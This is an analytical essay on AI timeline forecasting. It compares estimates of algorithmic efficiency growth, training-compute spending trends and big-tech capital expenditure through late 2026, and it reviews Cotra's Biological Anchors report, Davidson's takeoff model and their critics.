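| Grace, as Christiano read it | Several kinds of problem | 1.3x–1.9x | 6.7–8.3 |
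| Gundlach and colleagues | Small language models | 1.5x | 7.6 |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, with better data | 1.6x | 7.3 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet on images | 1.7x | 7.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, extended to 2023 compute | 2.1x | 6.4 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5x | 5.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | 2.8x | 5.7 |
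| Hernandez and Brown | Translation | 4x | 4.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined capability score | 6x | 4.3 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 16x–60x | 2.5–3.3 |

Replacing 1.7x with 6x brings the date forward by less than three years, because training compute is growing so fast that it does much of the work. If training compute grew only 1.4x a year, about as fast as the price-performance of machine-learning chips, the same two estimates would give about 16 years and 6.5 years. An error in the efficiency rate therefore matters most in forecasts that expect spending on compute to level off. (In the Biological Anchors report, Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's rate and lowered it to about 1.3x a year, where Epoch AI's later figure was 3x.)

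### Which estimates have held up

Hernandez and Brown's measurement is still valid for the task they chose, but it was too low for large language models. The 2024 estimate of roughly 3x a year has held up better. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that took about the same training compute and scores far higher on a test of general knowledge. The comparison implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two more figures in that range, a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3x based on the falling prices of open models.

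The usual interpretation of that rate has held up less well. Many forecasters took it as the speed at which researchers find better algorithms, wherever those algorithms are used. The experiments suggest that much of it came from better data and from a few inventions that help at large scale. Ho illustrates this with GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, language models released almost six years apart. At 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet their designs are not very different.

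Ho's own best guess is nonetheless 10x a year when all training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. The evidence supports gains of several times a year for large language models, but it is too weak to favor 3x over 6x with any confidence.

The largest gap in the measurements is training after text prediction, such as reinforcement learning. Companies publish too little about the compute they use for it for anyone to estimate a reliable trend. One study that Ho cites found that early reasoning models gained as much on some tests as a tenfold increase in training compute would have given them. Anthropic once put the yearly gain from this kind of training at 3x but gave no reasoning. Controlled experiments at large scale are also missing. Patel and Han's biggest runs used about a ten-millionth of the 10^26 FLOP that defines a frontier model under the law.

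It is also unclear how far efficiency gains depend on growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest they depend on it heavily. They estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in ten years, less than the 32-fold hardware gain under Moore's law. But Ho notes that models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute. Inventions that need ever larger runs can't explain this improvement, which he thinks probably came from better data.

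The answer matters for any forecast in which compute growth slows. In the invented example of a method whose advantage doubles with every tenfold rise in compute, efficiency grows 1.5x a year while training compute grows 4.1x. If growth in training compute then fell to 1.4x a year, a forecaster who kept the old efficiency rate would expect effective compute to rise a million-fold in about 18 years. But the efficiency gain would also fall, to about 1.1x a year, so the rise would take about 32 years.

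## Spending on AI

Growth in training compute slows when developers can't afford more compute or decide not to buy it. Several forecasters have tried to predict when this would happen by extending the trend in the cost of a training run until it reached the most anyone seemed likely to pay. Others assumed investors would keep paying and extended similar trends to predict how much they would spend. Cotra's Biological Anchors report also had to assume how fast spending would grow.

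### When would the money run out?

In July 2018, two months after OpenAI published its trend in training compute, Ryan Carey estimated in a guest post for AI Impacts how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. He put the computing cost of AlphaGo Zero, including experiments, at about $10 million. On OpenAI's figures, the compute used in the largest training run was growing tenfold about once a year, while the price of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

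Carey considered two limits. A company might spend $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and the trend would reach that between spring 2022 and early 2023. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share he gave for the Manhattan Project. That added little more than a year, taking the limit to between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Special chips that made computing 1,000 times cheaper would buy another three or four years. (Carey's footnotes turn a rate upside down at one point, which makes these waits three to six months too long.)

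*How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates the cost of the same trend from the price of renting Google's AI chips. A training run on the trend line would have cost about $450 million at the end of 2021. If that cost kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would pass the cost of the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson in May 2023, a year of the Apollo programme in October 2024 and the whole of US GDP in June 2026.

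Cheaper computing barely delayed the date when the largest training run would cost as much as US GDP. That date moved to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. The trend line's starting point mattered more. Lohn and Musser's line put the largest run of May 2020 at 1.7×10^24 FLOP. A line starting from AlphaGo Zero would have been almost 50 times higher by then and would have reached US GDP about 19 months sooner.

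The Apollo comparison also looks wrong. Lohn and Musser put the programme at 2.2% of GDP a year, but Carey's figures for NASA's peak year, $4.5 billion out of a GDP of $815 billion, give about 0.55%. The trend line is so steep that a fourfold error in the spending limit moves the date when spending reaches it by only seven months.

Lohn and Musser also calculated when the chips would run out. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year and that each lasted three years. By December 2025, a single model on the trend line would need all of them for their whole working lives. A tenfold error in the number of chips would move that date by less than a year. They gave no date for their third limit, the traffic between chips that share the work on one model. They mentioned electricity only in an endnote about carbon emissions.

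Both analyses were right that the trend couldn't last, but it ended long before the money ran out. GPT-3 fell well below the line in 2020, when it cost perhaps $4.6 million to train, about 1/4,000 of Carey's limit for a company. A spending limit gives the latest date at which a trend can break, but the trend may break much earlier for another reason, and the limit doesn't show how fast growth will be afterwards.

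Lohn and Musser expected progress to depend more on algorithms and applications than on scaling up compute. A follow-up, CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, still described demand for the largest models as slowing. But if Nesov's guess for Fable 5 is right, the compute used in the largest training run grew about 1,000-fold in the six years after GPT-3. Growth of 3x or 4x a year was affordable, but nobody could have kept paying for compute to double every 3.4 months.

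### A slower line and a later limit

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated training costs for 41 models that were among the ten largest of their time. The estimates included the electricity each run used and the value its chips lost during training. By this measure, costs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the most expensive at $40 million. Extending the trend gave a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027. Growth of 2.9x a year would move that date to spring 2026, and growth of 2.0x would move it to late 2027.

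The next table shows when one training run would reach various limits on each of the two lines.

| Limit on the cost of one run | OpenAI's trend, as Lohn and Musser priced it | 2.4x a year from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Spring 2022 | Late 2026 |
| $20 billion (Carey's company) | Mid-2023 | 2030 |
| $200 billion (Carey's government) | Mid-2024 | Late 2032 |
| $25 trillion (about all of US GDP) | Mid-2026 | 2038 |

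On the fast trend line, spending grows from the size of a company's research budget to the size of US GDP in three years. On the slow line this takes eight years, so a forecaster has to think much harder about who would pay and why. The price of computing also matters more on the slow line. If training compute grows 4x a year, doubling compute per dollar every two years delays the date when spending reaches US GDP by about three years, compared with 11 months on the fast line.

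### The billion-dollar training run

In 2023 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that within a year some group would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. The report graded this a miss in 2024 and now describes it as "overtaken by events". It defends the strict grade by arguing that a forecast must be judged against its deadline.

The trend that Cottier and colleagues measured implies a cost of about $160 million in autumn 2024, so spending had to be six times the trend for the prediction to come true. With a deadline of three or four years, the same prediction might have counted as correct. Scoring forecasts only as right or wrong treats one that is a year early the same as one that never comes true, so the error in years is more informative for comparing trend lines.

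The verdict also depends on what counts as spending. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. They attributed only a twentieth of that to the training run, because the chips could be used for other work afterwards. Purchase costs were growing 2.5x a year, and at that rate would have passed $1 billion around mid-2023, before the State of AI Report made its prediction.

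Counting only the compute for the final training run, a billion-dollar run may not have happened even by late 2026. At GPT-4's cost per FLOP, Nesov's figure of 3×10^26 FLOP for Fable 5 would cost $600 million. If chips have improved at the rate Epoch AI measured for machine learning, the cost is nearer $200 million. Experiments and salaries could still bring the total above $1 billion, since Cottier and colleagues thought developing a model might take up to four times the compute of the final run.

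### Two forecasts of continued growth

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* took the opposite approach to Carey's. It estimated how large a training run electricity, chips, data and communication delays would physically allow, and set aside whether anyone would pay for it. It concluded that a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, which is the size the largest runs would reach if they kept growing 4x a year from 2024. The cluster of chips for such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

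Electricity seemed likely to limit training runs first, followed by chips. Depending on how many chips manufacturers could make, the largest possible run in 2030 ranged from 10^29 to 5×10^30 FLOP. Growth of 4x a year would cover that fiftyfold range in less than three years. Epoch AI was forecasting what would be possible, so a smaller run in 2030 wouldn't prove it wrong. The 4x trend reaches about 8×10^26 FLOP by mid-2026, and Nesov's guess for Fable 5 is eight or nine months behind it.

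Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast AI spending in *Situational Awareness* (2024) using two trend lines, one for the largest training cluster and one for total annual investment in AI.

| Year | Cost of the largest cluster | Total AI investment that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Billions | $150 billion |
| 2026 | Tens of billions | $500 billion |
| 2028 | Hundreds of billions | $2 trillion |
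| 2030 | Over $1 trillion | $8 trillion |

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the computing power of the largest cluster to grow about 3x a year, continuing the trend in training compute. He expected total investment to only double each year, because a few leading companies would take a growing share of the chips. A trillion-dollar cluster would need 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity production. He thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI.

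Aschenbrenner also used different precedents for what a country can afford. AI investment of $1 trillion a year would be about 3% of US GDP, far above the 0.4% he gave for the Manhattan and Apollo programmes at their peaks. But British railway investment in the 1840s totalled about 40% of one year's GDP over a decade, and China has invested more than 40% of its GDP every year for two decades. These precedents vary so much that they could justify almost any limit on spending as a share of GDP. He expected electricity to be a tighter constraint than money.

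He has a financial interest in being believed. According to Fortune (2026), he turned the essay into the investment thesis of a hedge fund that manages more than $1.5 billion.

### What companies had spent by late 2026

The best public record of AI investment is the capital expenditure of the large technology companies, which is their spending on buildings and equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the year. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only about $51 billion of the company's $79 billion.

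Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put capital expenditure on AI alone, across all companies, at close to $1 trillion a year in May 2026. Aschenbrenner had forecast $500 billion for 2026 and $1 trillion by 2027, so investment was up to a year ahead of his forecast. More conventional forecasters were further off. Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the research firm Dell'Oro had expected spending on all data centres to reach $1 trillion by 2029, but a year later moved the date to 2026.

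Nvidia's sales support the same conclusion. The company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected data-centre revenue to reach about $25 billion a quarter soon. It has since slightly less than doubled each year, close to the growth rate he gave for total investment. He also estimated that chips make up about half the cost of a data centre. If so, Nvidia's sales alone imply spending of more than $800 billion a year.

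The technology companies' own spending grew more slowly than he forecast total investment would. Figures that Epoch AI took from company filings with the US financial regulator show that capital expenditure by the same four companies and Oracle grew about 70% a year from spring 2023 to early 2026. This trend has been very reliable over short periods. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and Bogaart and colleagues report that the companies spent $156.1 billion.

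Epoch AI used the same filings to test a new limit on spending, the cash from the companies' ordinary business. That cash was growing only 23% a year, so capital expenditure would overtake it in about the third quarter of 2026. Starting the fit in a different year moved that date by only about a quarter in either direction. For the individual companies, spending would overtake cash in about mid-2026 at Amazon, in early 2027 at Google's parent Alphabet, in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta and in 2028 at Microsoft.

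In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than their businesses brought in. Google did so about two quarters early and Meta a full year early, though a single quarter can be misleading, and Google's figure included a European fine. None of the three planned to spend less in response. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon expecting to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and thinks these three and Microsoft will probably pass $1 trillion that year. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending figure by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

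A company that has used up its cash flow can draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, so how much it can spend now depends on what investors think. Investors grew more doubtful in late 2026. Amazon's shares fell after its October results despite growth in its cloud business (Herrera, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, December 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) listed financing and the returns on AI spending among investors' worries.

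Spending was still rising when share prices fell, so the fall isn't evidence that the spending trend has broken. But it does make the trend less safe to extend, because the four companies would need investors' consent long before their spending reached the level the trend implies for 2031. If spending grew 1.7x a year, that level would be more than $10 trillion, close to the $11 trillion a year that Aschenbrenner gave as the American equivalent of everything China invests.

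### One run and the whole industry

Forecasters often use "spending on AI" for quantities that have grown at quite different rates.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of five technology companies, 2023–2026 | 1.7x |
| Cost of the largest training runs, 2016–2023 | 2.4x |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x |
| Anthropic's spending on compute, since 2023 | 4x |

The last two rates come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which also tracks the size of data centres. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. That is close to the 3x a year that Aschenbrenner forecast for the largest cluster. xAI's Colossus held the record at the start and opened with about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the record keeps growing 3.3x a year from there, it would reach the equivalent of a million H100s in mid-2026,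 as Aschenbrenner predicted.

The weakest part of his forecast seems to be his expectation that developers would use the largest clusters for ever larger training runs. If the AI Futures Project is right that no company did a substantially larger run in the year after GPT-4.5, clusters kept growing while runs did not. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was just under $10 billion, according to Epoch AI. A run of the size guessed for Fable 5 would cost $200 million to $600 million, or only 2% to 6% of that. The rest pays for experiments, other training and serving customers. A forecaster who inferred the size of the largest run from total investment would have predicted far too much training compute, and the reverse inference would have missed most of the growth in investment.

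Leading AI developers' spending can't keep growing faster than total AI investment for long. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and OpenAI alone had committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If the three companies' combined spending started at a quarter of the total and grew 3x to 4x a year while the total grew 1.7x, it would equal the total within about two and a half years. To extend the developers' growth past about 2028, a forecaster has to assume that total investment starts growing faster when it is already nearly $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI thinks would require dramatic changes in the economy.

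## The Biological Anchors report of 2020

Most of the forecasts covered so far extended the trend in a single quantity. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report extended three trends (the price of computing, spending on training, and algorithmic efficiency) and combined them to estimate how much effective compute a developer could afford in each future year. To estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, Cotra compared training a model with the natural processes that produced the human brain.

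Cotra was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the foundation had asked her when human-level AI would arrive. She narrowed the question to when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes this as an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI. Developers might find a cheaper route, so her answer is best read as a rough upper limit on the date.

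### How much compute training would take

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put the brain's speed at about 10^15 FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, given how sophisticated the network designs of 2020 seemed. A network of that speed, built like the largest ones of the time, would have about 3×10^14 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She then estimated the training compute as

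$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here *F* is the computation the model does in a "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much information as a person does in one second. *P* is the number of parameters, and the last term is how many rounds of feedback a model of that size needs. *H*, the effective horizon length, is how many subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a small change to the model was an improvement.

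A model that handles customer service calls could learn from feedback that arrives within minutes, and probably much sooner, since most of the skill lies in producing sensible sentences. Abilities that natural selection shaped over generations might need feedback that takes years to arrive. Cotra considered any horizon from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest uncertainty. With *F* at 10^16, a horizon of about eight hours (3×10^4 seconds) and 10^14 rounds of feedback, training takes 3×10^34 FLOP, or 100 billion times as much as GPT-3.

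She used three ranges of horizon length and three other anchors, each with a weight.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training costs what a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback over years | 10^33 | 10% |
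| Medium horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training costs what all animals have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six were too low.

At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 32, about three times the computation used to train GPT-3. Cotra set her median for the lifetime anchor 10,000 times higher because things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because developers had already come close to 10^24 FLOP without producing anything transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestral creatures were alive at any one time and that the average one computed about as fast as a nematode, a tiny worm.

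### When a developer could afford it

Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a million-fold. Spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, up to a total gain of between 100-fold and 100,000-fold, with both the rate and the limit depending on the anchor.

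Under the medium-horizon anchor, these trends imply that a developer can afford the training run in about 2048. GPT-3 cost perhaps $4.6 million for about 3×10^23 FLOP, or 7×10^16 FLOP per dollar. If prices halve every 2.5 years, a dollar buys about 1.5×10^20 FLOP in 2048, and $200 billion (about 1% of US GDP in 2020) buys 3×10^31. That is enough for the training run because better algorithms have by then cut the requirement from 3×10^34 to 3×10^31 FLOP, the thousandfold maximum assumed for this anchor.

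The full calculation gave each anchor a range of values and a weight, then combined them. The resulting probability of an affordable transformative model was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She had lowered the bar to AI that could automate research and development. She also thought short horizons were more likely to be enough, and allowed for early AI successes to attract money and speed up research. In a passage quoted in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, she attributed most of the change to further thought and conversation rather than to events. Replacing the medium-horizon median with the short-horizon one cuts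 the compute requirement by 2.5 orders of magnitude, which moves the forecast about six years earlier if effective compute grows 2.5x a year.

### Forecast and measured growth

John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) compared the growth rates in a later model by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, with Epoch AI's measurements. Scott Alexander extended the comparison to Cotra's report in a February 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. By his figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x.

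| Growth per year | Forecast (Alexander) | Measured (Alexander) | Cotra's trends after 2025 | Measured (Crox) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | – | – | 1.4x | 2.5x |
| Computing per dollar | – | – | 1.3x | 1.35x–1.6x |
| Training compute | 2.8x | 3.6x | 1.9x | 4x–5x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x | 1.2x–1.4x | 3x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x | about 2.5x | about 12x |

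The 2.8x is Alexander's 3.6x divided by the 1.3x for efficiency. He thought both forecasters came close on spending and on computing per dollar. They did not account for training runs getting longer, which also raises training compute.

His 3.6x a year is hard to reconcile with Cotra's own trends, which multiply to about 2.5x, the figure Crox also gives for Davidson's model. The higher figure may include the rapid rise in spending that Cotra expected before 2025, but the lower one fits her forecast better. Alexander puts the gap between the models of 2020 and the threshold at twelve orders of magnitude. At 2.5x a year, effective compute takes 30 years to grow that much, which gives 2050, Cotra's median. At 3.6x it takes 22 years, which gives 2042.

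Whichever figure is right, Cotra was furthest off on efficiency. If training compute grows 3.6x a year, the measured rate, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 18 years with efficiency growing 1.3x a year, 15 years at 1.7x and 12 years at 3x. If training compute grows only 1.9x a year, as in Cotra's trends after 2025, the waits are 31, 24 and 16 years. Her error in efficiency added so many years to the forecast partly because she expected the other trends to be slow.

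These waits assume that the measured growth continues for a decade or more. The measurements up to 2025 alone justify a smaller correction. A commenter on Alexander's retrospective recalled that Cotra had predicted the compute of the largest model of 2025 almost exactly. If so, her error by that year came only from efficiency, and five years of efficiency growth at 3x a year instead of 1.3x makes a difference of a factor of 65. At 2.5x a year, growth by a factor of 65 takes about four and a half years, so the correction would move her median from 2050 to about 2045. The median would move to the early 2030s only if the fast growth continued, and the largest training run may have grown little in the year after February 2025.

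### Why the efficiency rate was so low

Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's estimate that the computation needed to match AlexNet's performance fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. She also noted that commercial software for a kind of industrial planning problem had halved its running time every 13 months over 21 years. She deliberately chose slower rates of improvement than either.

She gave two reasons, which Alexander quotes. First, both results came from narrow problems with clear benchmarks that many researchers could work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so any reduction in the computation needed to train one would have to come indirectly, from work on other tasks. Second, a transformative model might need separate advances in, for example, vision, language and movement before the total computation needed to train it halved. She wrote that there was "massive room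 for judgment" and that some readers would adjust the rate in the other direction. She had spent less time on this than on the other three main parts of her model.

Using the published 1.7x would have shortened the wait by about three years if training compute grew at the faster rate, and by seven if it grew at the slower one. That figure is still well below 3x. Alexander has pointed out in Cotra's defence that there was hardly any other research to use. But Hernandez and Brown found 4x a year for translation, which is much closer to what GPT-3 did than labelling photographs is. Their result was a reason to consider faster rates, even if one task over three years was too little to base a forecast on.

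Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress also mattered, though Alexander doesn't discuss them. The next table repeats the medium-horizon calculation, assuming that the largest run costs $1 billion in 2025 and that spending then follows her trend.

| Efficiency growth per year | Date with a 1,000-fold ceiling | Date without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (Cotra) | 2048 | 2043 |
| 1.7x (Hernandez and Brown) | 2048 | 2039 |
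| 3x (Epoch AI) | 2048 | 2033 |

With the ceiling in place, the efficiency rate makes no difference, because algorithms reach the ceiling long before 2048 in every row. At 3x a year, they reach it in 2026. Cotra's own curve approaches the ceiling gradually, so a faster rate would have made her forecast slightly earlier. Alexander writes that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. For this anchor, that's true only if the correction also removes or raises the ceiling.

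### Dropping the extreme anchors

The evolution anchor drew a lot of ridicule, but according to Alexander, the estimates barely change if you drop it and every other anchor except the one for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days.

The weights explain why. With the anchors ordered from the lowest requirement to the highest, the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors make up 30% of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 60%. The halfway point therefore falls within the medium-horizon anchor, and it stays there if the lifetime and evolution anchors are removed. Although those two anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, they mainly affect the probabilities of very early and very late dates.

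Alexander also thinks the choice of horizon matters little on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. This is true for the average, because the short and long horizons offset each other, but not for a forecaster who has to choose one. The medians for the short and long horizons are five orders of magnitude apart, which is nearly 13 years of growth at 2.5x a year, or about five years at 10.7x.

If Nesov's guess of 3×10^26 FLOP for Fable 5 is right, and efficiency has grown 3x a year since 2020, the model's training was equivalent to about 2×10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, or about 20 times the lifetime anchor's median. Nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution had followed by December 2026. This is only mild evidence against the anchor, because the anchor covered a range of values and a model's effects take time to appear. The short-horizon median is about 500 times higher than Fable 5's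 effective training compute. Effective compute would reach that median in early 2029 if it grew 10.7x a year, and in early 2033 if it grew 2.5x. At the same rates, it would reach the medium-horizon median in 2031 or 2039.

Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* left out algorithmic progress. It projected that the largest training run would pass the lowest anchor's median around August 2030 and only three of the six anchors' medians by 2050.

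### Davidson's model and the date of 2030

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the latter would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as the former. He used Cotra's method to set the requirement for the final stage, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains, but he let AI speed up its own development along the way.

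The model has two feedback loops. First, investors who see impressive AI pay for larger training runs. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a "wakeup" point at which spending starts to grow faster. Second, AI does part of the research on chips and algorithms, which increases the total research effort. In the model's standard settings, each doubling of software research effort produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. According to Alexander, these additions moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox gives 2040 for the original version.

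Alexander writes that the model's forecast moves to 2030 when Crox uses Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox made two changes, and the measured growth rates account for only about half of the shift.

| Date of full automation | Requirement of 10^36 FLOP | Requirement of 2×10^32 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original growth, about 2.5x a year | 2040 | 2032 |
| Epoch AI's growth, about 12x a year | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

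Crox derived the lower requirement from his estimate that the best models of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, and that training them would have taken about 10^27 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Davidson had put the gap between automating 1% and 100% of tasks at six orders of magnitude. Using that gap to extrapolate from the 2024 models gives a requirement of 2×10^32 FLOP, 1/5,000 of the original.

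Crox calls this the more debatable of the two changes. His figure of 2.5% is based on tests of short programming and research tasks, and he accepts that the prediction would change substantially if the true figure were 0.25% or 15%. He estimated the effective compute of two of the three models from what the companies charged for using them. Nesov later relied on the same method and was misled about Anthropic's models.

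He then assumed that growth would slow as training runs became too expensive, and arrived at an average date of about 2030. His scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035. In the earliest, AI would be able to do every task by the end of 2026, which had not happened by early December.

### The main criticisms

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach because he didn't think the computation used by a brain, or by evolution, could be used to estimate how much a very different kind of machine would need. He expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant, and he expected AGI well before 2050. He also cited "Platt's law", a joke that every forecast puts AI about 30 years away, which fits the 2020 report's median of 2050.

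Yudkowsky had argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one sooner. Alexander accepts this reasoning and thinks Yudkowsky was right about the date, but so far wrong to expect a new method. In Alexander's view, deep learning itself turned out to be fast enough. Since 2020, AI has improved mostly through more compute and steady gains in efficiency, the quantities Cotra tracked.

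A published reply to Alexander's partial defence made two main objections. The first is that averaging several estimates helps only if the method of producing them is sound. Someone willing to include the computation of ancient worms may have made equally poor guesses for the more sensible anchors, and the middle isn't right just because the extremes cancel. I think this objection is correct as far as it goes. The median is stable because of how Cotra distributed the weights, so its stability isn't independent support for the medium-horizon anchor.

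The second objection is that reasoning models were the kind of change that Yudkowsky predicted. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, while earlier generations had each taken about 100 times as much as the one before. Alexander noticed the same change in 2024 but thought it too small to matter on Cotra's scale, and the size of the early gain supports his view. On some tests it was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, which is one of the twelve orders of magnitude, or about a year of growth at the measured rate. But if such gains keep coming, a forecast based on training compute will again give too late a date.

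The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the complicated model mostly amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue. He also mentioned that the efficiency forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks he was wrong about Moore's law but right that the answer depended on one or two weak inputs.

That seems slightly unfair to nostalgebraist, because the price of computing mattered a great deal in Cotra's published model. If effective compute is growing 2.5x a year and computing stops getting cheaper, growth falls to 1.9x a year, and effective compute takes 43 years instead of 30 to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. At the measured growth rate of 10.7x a year, the same change adds less than two years. Moore's law stopped being decisive only because spending and efficiency grew much faster than Cotra had forecast.

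In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values for how fast computing got cheaper and algorithms improved. He thought this made the model overconfident, and wanted distributions that could change over time. He also guessed correctly that efficiency would grow faster, and considered 2025 to 2040 the most likely period for transformative AI.

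A distribution over growth rates can include dates that a single rate would miss. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 expects training compute to grow 1.9x a year and gives equal chances to efficiency growth of 1.3x, 1.7x and 3x a year. These three efficiency rates lead to dates of 2051, 2044 and 2036, so a third of the probability falls on the mid-2030s, compared with none for a forecaster who used only 1.3x.

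Cotra addressed this uncertainty by publishing conservative and aggressive versions alongside her best guess. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% in the conservative version, 18% in her best guess and 45% in the aggressive version. But the average of the three is 22%, only slightly above her best guess. A distribution would have helped only if it included the true value. The two studies and the software trend she cited as her main evidence gave 1.3x to 1.9x a year, so a range based on them would also have missed 3x.

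David Roodman objected to how Cotra handled uncertainty. In an April 2020 review, quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he mainly criticised her "ecumenical" approach of including so many anchors. Bayesian reasoning combines two normally distributed estimates of the same quantity into one that is nearer to the more precise estimate. Cotra's weighted mixture instead keeps every anchor's range, so the result is much wider.

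In the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky defended Cotra on the grounds that the method was never meant to find an exact date. The year 2050 has not been proved wrong as an upper limit, but this defence doesn't justify the low probability of an early date. Cotra thought the model gave too much probability to early dates because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and her overall estimate for 2036 was 15%, slightly below the model's 18%.

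### Did the answer come before the calculation?

One commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubted that a single wrong input was to blame, and suggested that social pressure might have settled the answer in advance, without any intention to deceive. If Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable again. The commenter pointed to her 2022 revision, which moved in the same direction as general opinion, although she said events had little to do with it. The revision contained about five changes, none of them simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so she could reasonably have reached an earlier date in 2020 by other means.

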